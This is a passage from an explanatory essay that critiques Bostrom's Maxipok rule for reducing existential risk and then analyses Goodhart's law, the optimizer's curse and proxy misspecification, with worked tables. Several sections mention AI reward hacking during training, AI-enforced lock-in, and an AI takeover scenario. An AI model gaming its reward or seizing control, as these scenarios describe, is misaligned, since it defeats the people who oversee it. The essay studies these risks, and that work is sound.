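Adding up monetary benefits without weighting them is equivalent to using an exponent of 0, which implies that an extra pound is worth as much to a millionaire as to a poor family. Most defenders of the practice do not believe this, but argue that governments should choose the project with the largest total benefit and use taxes to share it out. In the transport example, a government could build the rail link, tax the suburb £9 million and give the money to the town. The suburb would then gain £3 million and the town £9 million, so both would do better than with the buses. Without the tax, the suburb would gain £12 million and the town nothing.

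## Maxipok, a one-term rule for the long-term future

Government indicators combine several quantities and usually look a few decades ahead. Bostrom's proposal for utilitarians has one term and covers the whole future. He called it Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. On his slides, Bostrom put this in place of the question mark, as an approximation to utilitarianism. It amounts to choosing the action with the highest score on

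Eval(action) = −P(existential catastrophe, given the action).

Bostrom (2013) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that either ends Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or permanently and drastically reduces what it could become. People can therefore survive one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a critique of Maxipok from the research organisation Forethought, gives the examples of a world dictatorship that never ends and an AI system that takes control but keeps humans alive, much as people keep giant pandas.

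### The argument from the size of the future

The utilitarian case for the rule comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would mean more than 10¹³ fewer lives. Simulated people would raise the figure. A star might power 10⁴² computer operations a second and a human brain might need 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could support 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated lives a century.

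Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could speed up settlement by years or decades at most. If a settled supercluster would last a billion years, an extra percentage point in the chance of settling it is worth 10 million years of its existence. Bostrom therefore concluded that utilitarians could simplify "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" to "Minimize existential risk!"

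Bostrom's argument allows welfare to include more than pleasure, such as friendship, character or the appreciation of beauty. But it requires extra lives to keep adding value, so it fails for someone who cares only about average welfare. For someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway, Bostrom wrote, sudden extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. This is a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, but it does not outweigh everything else. If people alive now had some chance of living long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies, they would also have a reason to want faster progress, even at some risk. Maxipok is therefore a much better proxy for total utilitarianism and similar views than for some other accounts of goodness.

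The rule also depends on the future being long. Suppose civilisation faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century. If it survives this century, it will last another 500 years on average, so removing one percentage point of the current risk gains about five years. The philosopher David Thorstad has raised this kind of objection. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, suggests a probability of 5 or 10 per cent that something, such as space settlement, will make survival secure. With a 5 per cent chance of a billion secure years, removing one percentage point of current risk is worth 500,000 years. That is far more than any delay people are likely to cause, but the figure depends on a guess about conditions nobody has observed.

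### From one term to a list of signposts

In the 2014 talk, Bostrom called Maxipok "at best, a rule of thumb" and said it would not always give the right answer. One exception he named was a possible future so hellish that avoiding it would be worth a slightly higher risk of ordinary existential catastrophe. Another was a slight but permanent change in the course of civilisation.

Maxipok is easier to apply than "maximise expected value", but few people can tell how an ordinary action affects the risk of existential catastrophe. Bostrom therefore broke the rule down again:

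Eval(Maxipok) = f(wisdom, coordination, differential technological development, …)

He did not specify the function f, but his picture of humanity's position suggests that it is not a weighted sum. He compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which is unstable there but would be stable on the launch pad or in space. Burning just enough fuel to hover would only prolong the danger. To reach a safe state, humanity needs powerful technology, enough coordination not to use it in war, and enough insight not to destroy itself by accident. If so, the same technology could reduce the risk in a wise and peaceful world and increase it in a divided one, so no fixed weight for technology would be right in both.

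Under Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so the order in which technologies arrive matters as well as the speed. For example, he preferred superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not remove those of superintelligence.

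He then listed more specific quantities and guessed whether a follower of Maxipok should want more or less of each. He called these guesses very tentative.

| Bostrom's guess in 2014 | Signposts |
|---|---|
| More or faster | Biological enhancement of human thinking; solutions to the problem of controlling AI; the lead of the front-runner in AI; the effective altruism movement; international peace and cooperation |
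| Less or slower | Computer hardware; artificial intelligence; nanotechnology |
| Less or slower, with more doubt | Emulation of whole brains on computers; synthetic biology |
| Unknown | Economic growth; prevention of small and medium-sized catastrophes |

Bostrom wanted slower progress in hardware because faster computers would probably bring AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and might let people build it with less understanding of what they were doing. He wanted the leading AI project to be years ahead so that it could slow down and add safety measures without being overtaken. A small catastrophe might prompt better safeguards against large ones, and a civilisation that had collapsed and recovered might be more careful or less careful than before.

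The question mark beside economic growth is the most surprising entry, since GDP is the first term of Bostrom's own policy formula and Cowen made growth the main aim of policy. Growth pays for medicine and schools, but it also speeds up dangerous technologies. Bostrom's example was a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list and saves everyone a little time. The main long-term effect might be to bring AI slightly closer, in which case the secretary may have made the world worse in expectation. A quantity that tracks welfare well over ten years can therefore be useless for judging existential risk. The example also shows that even with Maxipok's components identified, it is hard to tell whether an action helps. Bostrom's reasoning about whether to fund nanotechnology changed direction six times before he stopped.

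### Separating survival from what follows it

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) objected that the size of the future gives a reason to care about everything that affects humanity's long-term potential, not only existential risk. Permanently raising the welfare of future people by 1 per cent would also do an astronomical amount of good. Philosophers call such improvements trajectory changes. According to *Past and future trajectory changes*, they have to be "sticky" and improve the long-term future by some means other than preventing existential catastrophe.

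The Forethought paper turns this objection into a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and let K be the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. Write Px and Kx for their values if someone takes action x, and Pb and Kb for their values under a baseline in which that person wastes the time or money. If a future after a catastrophe is worth 0, the expected value of the future is P × K. The action therefore changes it by

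Px × Kx − Pb × Kb.

Subtracting Px × Kb and adding it back gives

(Px × Kb − Pb × Kb) + (Px × Kx − Px × Kb),

which simplifies to

**(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb).**

The term before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The term after it is the trajectory impact, the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe occurs. Maxipok uses only P, so it leaves out the trajectory impact.

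*Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates the danger with a world in which small terrorist groups could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0. It would also reduce cultural diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all later times. If Kb is 1, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, yet Maxipok recommends the government. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change the initial risk.

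| Extinction risk without the government | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total | Maxipok's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 | Form it |
| 5% | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | Form it |
| 10% | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 | Form it |

In this example, Maxipok gives the wrong answer only when the risk is below 5 per cent. This does not refute Bostrom, who had already named slight trajectory changes as an exception. But the regret could be much larger in other cases. Suppose a loss counts as "drastic" if it destroys at least 90 per cent of the future's potential value. Maxipok would then choose a certain future worth 0.11 over a 99 per cent chance of one worth 1, because 0.11 is just enough to avoid a drastic loss. The rule can be safe only if futures of such intermediate value are rare.

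### Whether futures fall into two groups

Bostrom accepted this condition in a reply to Beckstead, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if their values vary continuously. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi 2026), an online forum summary of the Forethought paper, calls this assumption Dichotomy. Its exact form is that the value of the future will almost certainly be near zero or near some high value, and that nothing anyone does can move it outside those two clusters.

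If that is true, and people can meaningfully change the probability of catastrophe, nearly all the good they can do for the future comes from moving probability from the low cluster to the high one. The less risk people can remove, the tighter the high cluster must be for Maxipok to be safe. If the futures in that cluster range in value from 0.98 to 1, raising K from 0.98 to 0.99 does about as much good as removing one percentage point of extinction risk. Someone who can remove only a tenth of a percentage point needs a much tighter cluster.

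Bostrom's 2014 talk offers some support for Dichotomy. He thought humanity's present level of technology was unstable over long periods, so civilisation would probably either decline until it died out or advance until it spread through space, and then keep going. This explains why survival may be all or nothing, but it doesn't show that all civilisations that spread through space will be about equally good.

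### Convergence on the best society

In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom mentioned the idea that many reasonably good civilisations would, over time, approach the best possible course. The Forethought paper compares this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. On this view, a society good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90 per cent.

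The main counterexample is an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Less extreme societies could also fail to discover what is good, or could discover it but be unable to act on it because of earlier decisions.

According to one economic argument for convergence, most resources in a very rich future could go to moral aims even if people's moral concern is weak. Each extra unit of wealth that people spend on themselves benefits them less than the last, but they may value each extra unit of good they do for the world about equally. Suppose someone gets 100 × ln(*x*) from spending *x* on herself and 0.01 × *y* from spending *y* on moral aims. Spending one more unit on herself adds about 100/*x*, which falls to 0.01, the value of a unit spent on moral aims, when *x* reaches 10,000. If she has 10,000 units, she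 spends everything on herself, and if she has a million, she spends 99 per cent of it on moral aims.

*Beyond Existential Risk* raises two problems for this argument. First, some selfish desires don't fade with wealth. A person might want to live as long as possible or collect star systems as others collect stamps, and if many people each want to be the richest person alive, their competition can use up any amount of wealth. Second, moral aims can be mistaken, and a rich society might spend its wealth on endless temples to a favoured god.

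A commenter on *Against Maxipok* replied that moral aims might still converge. If people want to do what is morally best, rather than to help cows or chickens in particular, they have a reason to pool their evidence, and theorems about rational agreement suggest that their opinions would then converge. Those theorems assume that people start with the same probabilities, but people who disagree about ethics may not. And if everyone converged on the same mistake, the future might be predictable but not very good.

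### A ceiling on value

A second defence of Dichotomy relies on an upper limit to how good a future can be. If the limit is low enough, almost any decent future will come close to it. One version, bounded total utilitarianism, scores total welfare T with a function such as T/(1 + T), which never reaches 1. A total of 99 scores 0.99 and a total of 9,999 scores 0.9999, so a future with about a hundred times as much welfare is only 1 per cent better.

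This idea has some intuitive appeal. The Forethought paper describes a future in which a hundred billion people at any time live free and wonderfully happy lives on a restored Earth or beyond it. Few people would give up that future for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. But the limit has to fall within a narrow range, low enough that most surviving civilisations approach it but high enough that the present world hasn't already done so. If the present world were already close to the limit, little would be at stake in the long-term future.

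The formula also makes the value of an action depend on people the action cannot affect. If nobody else exists, the function above gives a civilisation that produces 20 units of welfare a score of 0.95 and one that produces 10 units a score of 0.91, so the larger total is hardly better. If distant alien societies already have 999 units, the larger civilisation adds 1.98 times as much value as the smaller one. In a universe with many aliens, bounded value therefore behaves almost like unbounded value, and the two clusters disappear.

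A limit on how bad a future can be is much harder to believe in. Ten solar systems full of beings in agony seem about ten times as bad as one. If goodness has a limit but badness doesn't, bad futures vary widely in value instead of clustering together, and this view may even count against survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If the happy society described above is already near the limit of goodness, a future that filled all those systems with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of that future would outweigh everything good about survival, and Maxipok would then give the wrong recommendation.

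One forum reader doubted that such futures are possible on a large scale, because beings who preferred death to life could end their lives. The reader made an exception for suffering deliberately created as a threat. But the objection applies only to beings who are able to end their lives, and people who keep prisoners or animals don't usually let them do so. The objection would also have to bring the probability of such a future below one in 10²² to restore the case for survival on this view, and no argument about what future beings will be free to do can support that much confidence.

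### Whether the best is far better than the rest

The third defence supposes that the best way to use matter and energy produces vastly more value than almost any other likely use. The Forethought paper calls the hypothetical best product "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, valorium would be whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A future not directed at producing valorium would then be worth almost nothing in comparison, however pleasant it looked. The paper's specific test is whether the best use is more than a thousand times as good as the average of the other likely uses that have positive value.

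A mistake can easily produce a number that large. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but people will not choose arrangements at random. Car factories make cars even though almost no possible arrangement of metal is a car.

The evidence about human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness rise roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of a light makes it seem brighter by about the same amount. Pleasure may follow the same pattern within one kind of experience, even if one kind, such as holding a newborn child, is far better than another, such as eating ice cream.

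A choice between a guarantee and a gamble tests the thousandfold claim more directly. One option guarantees ten years as good as the best moments of your life. The other offers a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. If the best possible experience were more than a thousand times as good as your best moments, the gamble would be better. Intuitively, the guarantee seems better, or at least the gamble does not seem clearly better. But human intuition may be a poor guide because people did not evolve to be happy. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time, which may explain why pain can be so much more intense than joy.

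*Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on this defence, which seems right, since a twofold difference between a person's best experiences is far smaller than a thousandfold one.

### Divided resources and divided opinions

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of space and use them differently. The total value depends on the share that goes to the best use. If that share is 30 per cent and every other use is a thousandth as good, the future is worth about 0.30 of the maximum. Removing one percentage point of extinction risk adds 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. Raising the share from 30 to 31 per cent adds almost 0.01 if civilisation survives, more than three times as much. But raising the share prevents no existential catastrophe, so it doesn't count under Maxipok.

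One reader replied on the forum that a very fine division would support Dichotomy instead. Suppose 10,000 groups of equal size each have an independent 30 per cent chance of choosing the best use. The share that choose it will nearly always be between 28 and 32 per cent, so surviving futures will be similar in value. This argument depends on the groups choosing independently, but a single earlier event could affect all of them. A treaty that decides who may settle space, or the values built into AI systems that every group uses, could raise each group's chance from 30 to 40 per cent and make surviving futures in general more valuable.

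Another reader accepted that the best uses of resources are probably far better than the others but still thought the share devoted to them was crucial. On this view, most of the future's value depends on whether people reflect thoroughly on morality and what proportion of resources they use according to their conclusions. The reader thus accepted the claim behind the third defence of Dichotomy but rejected Dichotomy itself.

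Uncertainty further weakens the case for Maxipok. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance to the view that the future's value is either 0 or 1, and a 50 per cent chance to the view that it is equally likely to fall anywhere between them. There is then a 40 per cent chance that the value lies between 0.1 and 0.9, which is far too high for Dichotomy to hold.

A defender could answer that the stakes are higher if Dichotomy is true, so people should act as if it were. This requires a common scale for different moral theories. One method treats some ordinary harm, such as a stubbed toe, as equally bad on all of them. The best futures are then far more valuable on the view that valorium is a thousand times as good as the alternatives, and that view can dominate the calculation even if it is improbable. But the same reasoning favours still more extreme views. If each view multiplies the value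 of the best use by 100 and is ten times less likely than the one before, it contributes ten times as much to the expected value as the one before, and the sum has no limit. A method that always gives the most weight to the most extreme theory does little to support a practical rule.

### Whether anything but extinction lasts

Someone could reject Dichotomy and still defend a focus on survival, on the ground that other improvements don't last. Empires, religions and constitutions have all changed, so an improvement made today may have no effect in a million years. In the decomposition, this lowers the expected value of trajectory changes. A reform that would raise the value of the future by 5 per cent if it lasted, but has only a one-in-fifty chance of lasting, raises expected value by 0.1 per cent. Removing a tenth of a percentage point of extinction risk has the same effect when Kb is 1.

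MacAskill and Assadi answer that this century may bring lock-in, a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They think lock-in is at least as likely as extinction and describe two ways it could happen. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because software can copy itself exactly, store backups and check whether its goals have changed. Groups that settle different star systems might also keep them forever, if the distances between stars make defence much easier than attack. Temporary power could therefore have permanent effects. A dictator might use ten years in power to secure another twenty, and then gain AI that makes the regime permanent.

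A forum reader questioned how stable such systems would be. An AI system that keeps learning may change its beliefs about how to pursue its goals, and the concepts people used to state those goals may change in meaning. Random variation in the system's behaviour could also give a locked-in society occasional chances to escape, and even rare chances add up over billions of years. But the objection also weakens some applications of Maxipok, since a dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. If only extinction lasts, the right rule is to maximise the chance that civilisation survives, and *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that this rule would not even give us a reason to oppose an AI takeover that replaced humanity with a lasting civilisation of machines.

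### Maxipok compared with other rules

The strongest replies to the critique defend Maxipok as a heuristic. One reader of *Against Maxipok* objected to calling the rule false, since a rule of thumb can only be more or less useful than the alternatives. The Forethought paper tests the much stronger claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is nearly best overall is also close to nearly best at reducing existential risk. Even if some actions are exceptions, people may not be able to identify them, and looking for them may not lead to better decisions.

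The same reader proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy. Most lasting changes that take civilisation away from the best futures might leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could have had. Such changes would count as existential catastrophes, so anyone following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. The world government that loses 5 per cent of the value would be a rare exception. This version is more plausible than the strict one, but it needs evidence about how much value typical lock-ins lose, which the arguments about valorium do not provide.

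Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. As another reader noted, the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. In Bostrom's terms, "improve what gets locked in" is a signpost whose direction people dispute.

MacAskill and Assadi propose a wider category, "grand challenges", which covers any event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Some of their suggestions avoid the dispute about values. Governments could put expiry dates on major treaties so that later generations have to renew them, temporarily ban space settlement, or spread control of AI among several countries and companies. These measures would keep options open while people learn more, which is close to what Bostrom wanted from wisdom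 and coordination. The two approaches differ when safety requires a permanent concentration of power. A world government is an extreme form of the international cooperation that Bostrom marked with a "Yes", and whether it would be an improvement depends on K as well as P.

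## What happens when an approximate criterion is maximised

Someone who followed Maxipok strictly would accept the world government in Forethought's example, despite a drawback that the rule leaves out. If few options have such a drawback, the omission will seldom matter to someone who picks at random. It matters far more to someone who searches for the highest score, because the search tends to find options that the criterion overrates. Berliner's horizon effect is an example from chess.

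The general problem goes by the name of Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the better-known wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". At least three different things can go wrong:

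- Selection error: every score contains some error, and the highest score probably contains a large error in its favour.
- Extrapolation: the proxy tracks value among familiar options, but the option with the highest score is unlike them.
- Manipulation: people who know what the score rewards raise it without adding any value.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls these regressional, extremal and adversarial Goodhart, following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. It also lists causal Goodhart, in which someone changes the proxy without changing what it indicates, for example by warming a thermometer to try to heat a room.

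### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an option scores 3, its value and its error must add up to 3. Neither is likely to be the larger, because they have the same distribution, so on average each contributes 1.5. In general,

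expected value of an option, given its score = score ÷ 2.

Scores are more spread out than values because they also contain the errors, and their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 options has a value of about 2.5 on average, so the highest of 100 scores is about 1.41 × 2.5 = 3.5. The option with that score has a value of about 1.8. Someone who takes the scores at face value therefore expects 3.5 but gets 1.8. The best option would have given them 2.5, so their regret is 0.7.

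| Options | Highest score | Worth of the option with that score | Worth of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, gave this disappointment its name. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. No estimate is biased, yet the highest of the three averages 0.85. The curse is weaker when the options really differ. According to Smith and Winkler's *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007), the expected disappointment is 0.54 if the true values are 1 apart, and the person picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. If they are 3 apart, the disappointment is only 0.07 and the person picks correctly 98 per cent of the time. (The original paper gave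 0.22 for values 1 apart, because of an error in the simulation.)

Despite this selection error, the option with the highest score still has the highest expected value if all the estimates are equally reliable and the errors are normal, and the table shows that a wider search finds better options. The result changes if errors are heavy-tailed, which means that very large errors are rare but much more common than a bell curve implies. Suppose one score in 10,000 also contains a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point, that adds 20 to it whatever the option's value.

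| Options | Worth of the winner, normal errors only | Worth of the winner, with rare blunders |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

There is probably no blunder among 100 options. Among 10,000 there is typically one, and the search selects it even if it is worthless, so the wider search gives a worse result. Among a million there are about 100, and the search selects the highest-scoring one, so it does no better than a search of 100 options.

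In this example all the blunders are the same size. If their sizes also vary widely, even that last advantage can disappear. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of value and have a much heavier tail, options with extremely high scores are worth no more on average than options in general. It also proves that if the errors are still independent but have a light enough tail, and value has no upper limit, the average worth of the options that pass a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises.

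This failure can occur even when score and value are highly correlated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, when errors are heavy-tailed, selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation. That share is about half at a correlation of 0.9 and 14 per cent at 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Dawes's equal-weight sum had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values of the ellipses. If its errors had been heavy-tailed, selecting less than the top quarter could have been counterproductive.

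These results assume that errors are independent of value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that harder selection still raises value if value and error are both normally distributed and value varies more than error. But they also constructed a case in which the largest errors tend to belong to the least valuable options, and harder selection pushes value down to its minimum. A moral criterion might have errors like that if the options it misjudged most were atrocities with some large measurable benefit.

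### Options unlike the familiar ones

A proxy can fail at the extreme even if its scores contain no random error. Suppose the health benefit of exercising for *h* hours a week is 20*h* − *h*², and a doctor uses the rule "more exercise is better". Her patients exercise for between 0 and 7 hours, and the rule ranks all of them correctly. For example, the benefit is 51 at 3 hours and 91 at 7 hours. The benefit peaks at 100 with 10 hours of exercise, and a patient who maximised exercise and reached 30 hours would have a benefit of −300. More data about the doctor's existing patients would not have revealed the problem, because the rule has no exceptions among them.

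*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same mechanism in the training of AI systems. Early in training, answers that score higher are usually better. Stronger optimisation moves the system towards kinds of answer that were rare in the data used to build the scoring rule, and for these the score may reward only superficial signs of quality.

A doctor can check whether a measure of health has failed by examining the patient, but in ethics it can be hard to tell whether an extreme case has exposed an error. Judging by total welfare gives the same answer as most people's judgement about whether to relieve someone's pain. When a maximiser can also choose how many people exist, the highest total may belong to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, as in the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who treats total welfare as a proxy will conclude that the proxy is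 unreliable in this case, while a total utilitarian will conclude that ordinary judgement is.

### People who know the target

Cheating in the public schools of Atlanta, Georgia, is a well-documented case of manipulation. The district set its schools targets for state test results, paid bonuses to staff at schools that met them, and pressured principals whose schools did not. The governor appointed special investigators after an unusual number of answers had been changed from wrong to right. They reported in 2011 that they had found cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 teachers and principals, 82 of whom confessed. Some had erased pupils' wrong answers and filled in the right ones.

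Test results can be a reasonable guide to learning when nobody's pay depends on them. In Atlanta the incentive led staff to falsify results, so the errors were largest where the pressure was greatest. Averaging several tests would not have helped if the same staff had handled all the papers. The false results could also harm pupils, since a child who appears to have passed may not get extra teaching.

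A published moral criterion would give people similar incentives. If a charity distributes aid by a score for hardship, applicants have a reason to appear worse off than they are. If a government satisfies whichever desires are strongest, people have a reason to exaggerate theirs. Shannon's weights were less vulnerable to this problem because chess pieces do not react to how they are scored, although an opponent who knows the weights can set traps for the program.

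### Factors that the formula leaves out

Yudkowsky claimed that human values are complex, and he concluded from this in *Fake Utility Functions* that a superintelligent machine with every human value but one could produce a result worse than death. His example was a machine that gives people everything they want except control over their own lives.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, an early mathematical treatment that first appeared in 2020, worked out when an omission has such effects. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. An agent acts for that person under three conditions:

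- All the attributes draw on a shared and limited resource.
- The agent's proxy includes some of the attributes and omits the rest.
- The agent keeps raising the proxy towards the highest level it can reach.

If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the agent could raise its score by reducing one a little further and using the freed resource for an attribute in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the person's welfare can fall below any given level. This requires that some omitted attribute can fall low enough, and that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

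Bostrom's policy formula can illustrate the result. Suppose a government divides 100 units of resources among GDP, employment, equality and the environment, and doubling the resources for any one of them adds a point to true value. Officials maximise the first three and leave out the environment.

| Units for each of the three included goals | Units for the environment | True value |
|---|---|---|
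| 16 (the start) | 52 | 17.7 |
| 25 | 25 | 18.6 |
| 30 | 10 | 18.0 |
| 33 | 1 | 15.1 |
| 33.33 | 0.01 | 8.5 |

At first the officials make things better, because the environment began with more than its best share. Further optimisation starts to undo the gain, and the harm depends on how low the environment's share can fall. If the law guaranteed it ten units, the country would still end up better off than before. Without any minimum, true value would fall without limit.

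The assumption that the attributes always compete is the easiest to reject. Cowen's case for growth assumes that many of them rise together, and a government that poisoned its rivers would eventually lose harvests and workers. A maximiser of GDP would therefore have a reason to protect the rivers, but only as far as doing so added to GDP. The harm would be smaller than if the attributes always competed, but it might still be unacceptable.

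Another objection to the model, which Neth raised in a 2026 assessment, is that a proxy might take account of every attribute but combine them too simply. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues report this objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) and find a condition under which such proxies can also be catastrophic.

Cross and colleagues also show that a single error in a proxy can be enough to cause disaster. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which allow four outcomes. People value them at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. The agent's scores match the first three, but it gives the crash a score of 1, so a powerful enough maximiser will cause the crash. In any finite world where no outcome is perfect, a proxy can be wrong about only one outcome and still lead to the worst one. This shows only that such proxies are possible, and most single errors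 would not give the top score to a disaster.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which virtually any fixed objective about outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent pursuing it is capable enough. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want, and a compact formula contains very little. In the paper's example, a robot that moves its joints at random falls over and does no great harm, but a superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of what its camera sees may rearrange the world into something that people would find worthless. The results apply to settings where nearly all possible outcomes are far worse than the present and the agent knows its environment well enough to find the exact maximum, which is very different from the situation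 of an official comparing five policies.

Even a formula that omits nothing can fail if it counts a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows this with a small decision problem, restated here as a story about a relief fund. Spending the fund does 100 units of good, and refilling it takes the rest of a 50-year cycle, so the best policy averages 2 units of good a year. Suppose the formula awards one point per unit of good, plus 5 points for each year the fund is full. Repeatedly spending and refilling the fund earns about 2 points a year, while never spending it earns 5. A maximiser therefore keeps the fund full forever and does no good, even though the formula awards only a twentieth as many points for a year with a full fund as for spending it. GDP and employment, the first two terms in Bostrom's policy formula, are largely means.

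### Ways to limit the damage

Smith and Winkler's remedy for selection error is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which shrinks it towards the average. If the average option is worth 0,

adjusted estimate = score × (variance of true values) ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors).

In the first example both variances were 1, so the adjustment halved every score and left the ranking unchanged. The adjustment can change the ranking when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose true values have a variance of 1. A charity scores 4 in a small pilot study with an error variance of 3, and another scores 3 in a large trial with an error variance of 0.5. Their adjusted estimates are 1 and 2, so the second charity is the better choice. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to A/B tests,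 the randomised trials that companies use to compare versions of a product. Bostrom gives an informal version of the adjustment when he advises that a new argument should change expected values by less than first seems right.

Shrinkage lowers the scores of options that really are exceptional along with those that scored well by luck. It also requires an estimate of how widely true values vary, which nobody can get from a record of moral goodness. It doesn't correct for a factor that every estimate leaves out.

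Another approach is to stop short of the maximum. Cross and colleagues describe Jessica Taylor's proposal for a "quantilizer", which picks at random from the top fraction of the options, such as the best-scoring 1 per cent. Suppose one option in 10,000 is a disaster. Even if every disaster scores in the top 1 per cent, they make up only one in a hundred of the options there, so the quantilizer has at most a 1 per cent chance of picking one. A maximiser would be certain to pick a disaster if one had the highest score.

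In the earlier example with rare blunders, a random pick from the top 1 per cent is worth about 1.9 on average, compared with 1.1 from maximising over 10,000 options. But if all the errors are normal, maximising over a million options yields 3.4, so the cautious choice loses almost half the value. The protection also weakens with repetition, since a 1 per cent risk taken a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster. It offers little safety if disasters are common among the options. Marklund and colleagues reach the related conclusion that limiting capability by the right amount prevents catastrophe and still produces valuable results, but someone has to find that amount.

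Fixed constraints protect particular things from the maximiser. Cowen, for example, limits the pursuit of growth to options that respect basic rights. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, because nothing outside the proxy has changed. But in the policy example, this rule would fix the environment at 52 units and block the improvement from 17.7 to 18.6. The constraint also has to cover the right attributes. People who could list every attribute they had left out could have included them all in the formula, and a constraint that covers only the ones they remembered leaves the rest unprotected.

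Revising the proxy requires less foresight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps improve matters if the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most at the margin and the agent wastes no resources. In the policy example, officials should favour GDP, employment and equality at the start, because another unit does more good there than in the environment. They should stop when all four have 25 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee of reaching the best possible state requires a different proxy. At each step it must contain the attributes that matter most and least at the margin, and the agent must hold all the others constant while it trades these off against each other.

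Revising a proxy works only if people notice what is happening to the factors it leaves out and can change it before the damage is permanent. Officials can revise a hospital target after a bad year, but it would be too late to revise the rules for settling space once other civilisations have occupied it. Revisions also make the proxy less predictable, and whoever controls them can use them to excuse poor results.

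Bostrom's parliament of moral theories addresses the danger of maximising the wrong theory. A person who gives a 60 per cent chance to one theory and 40 per cent to another might face the following choice:

| Policy | Value on the first theory | Value on the second theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

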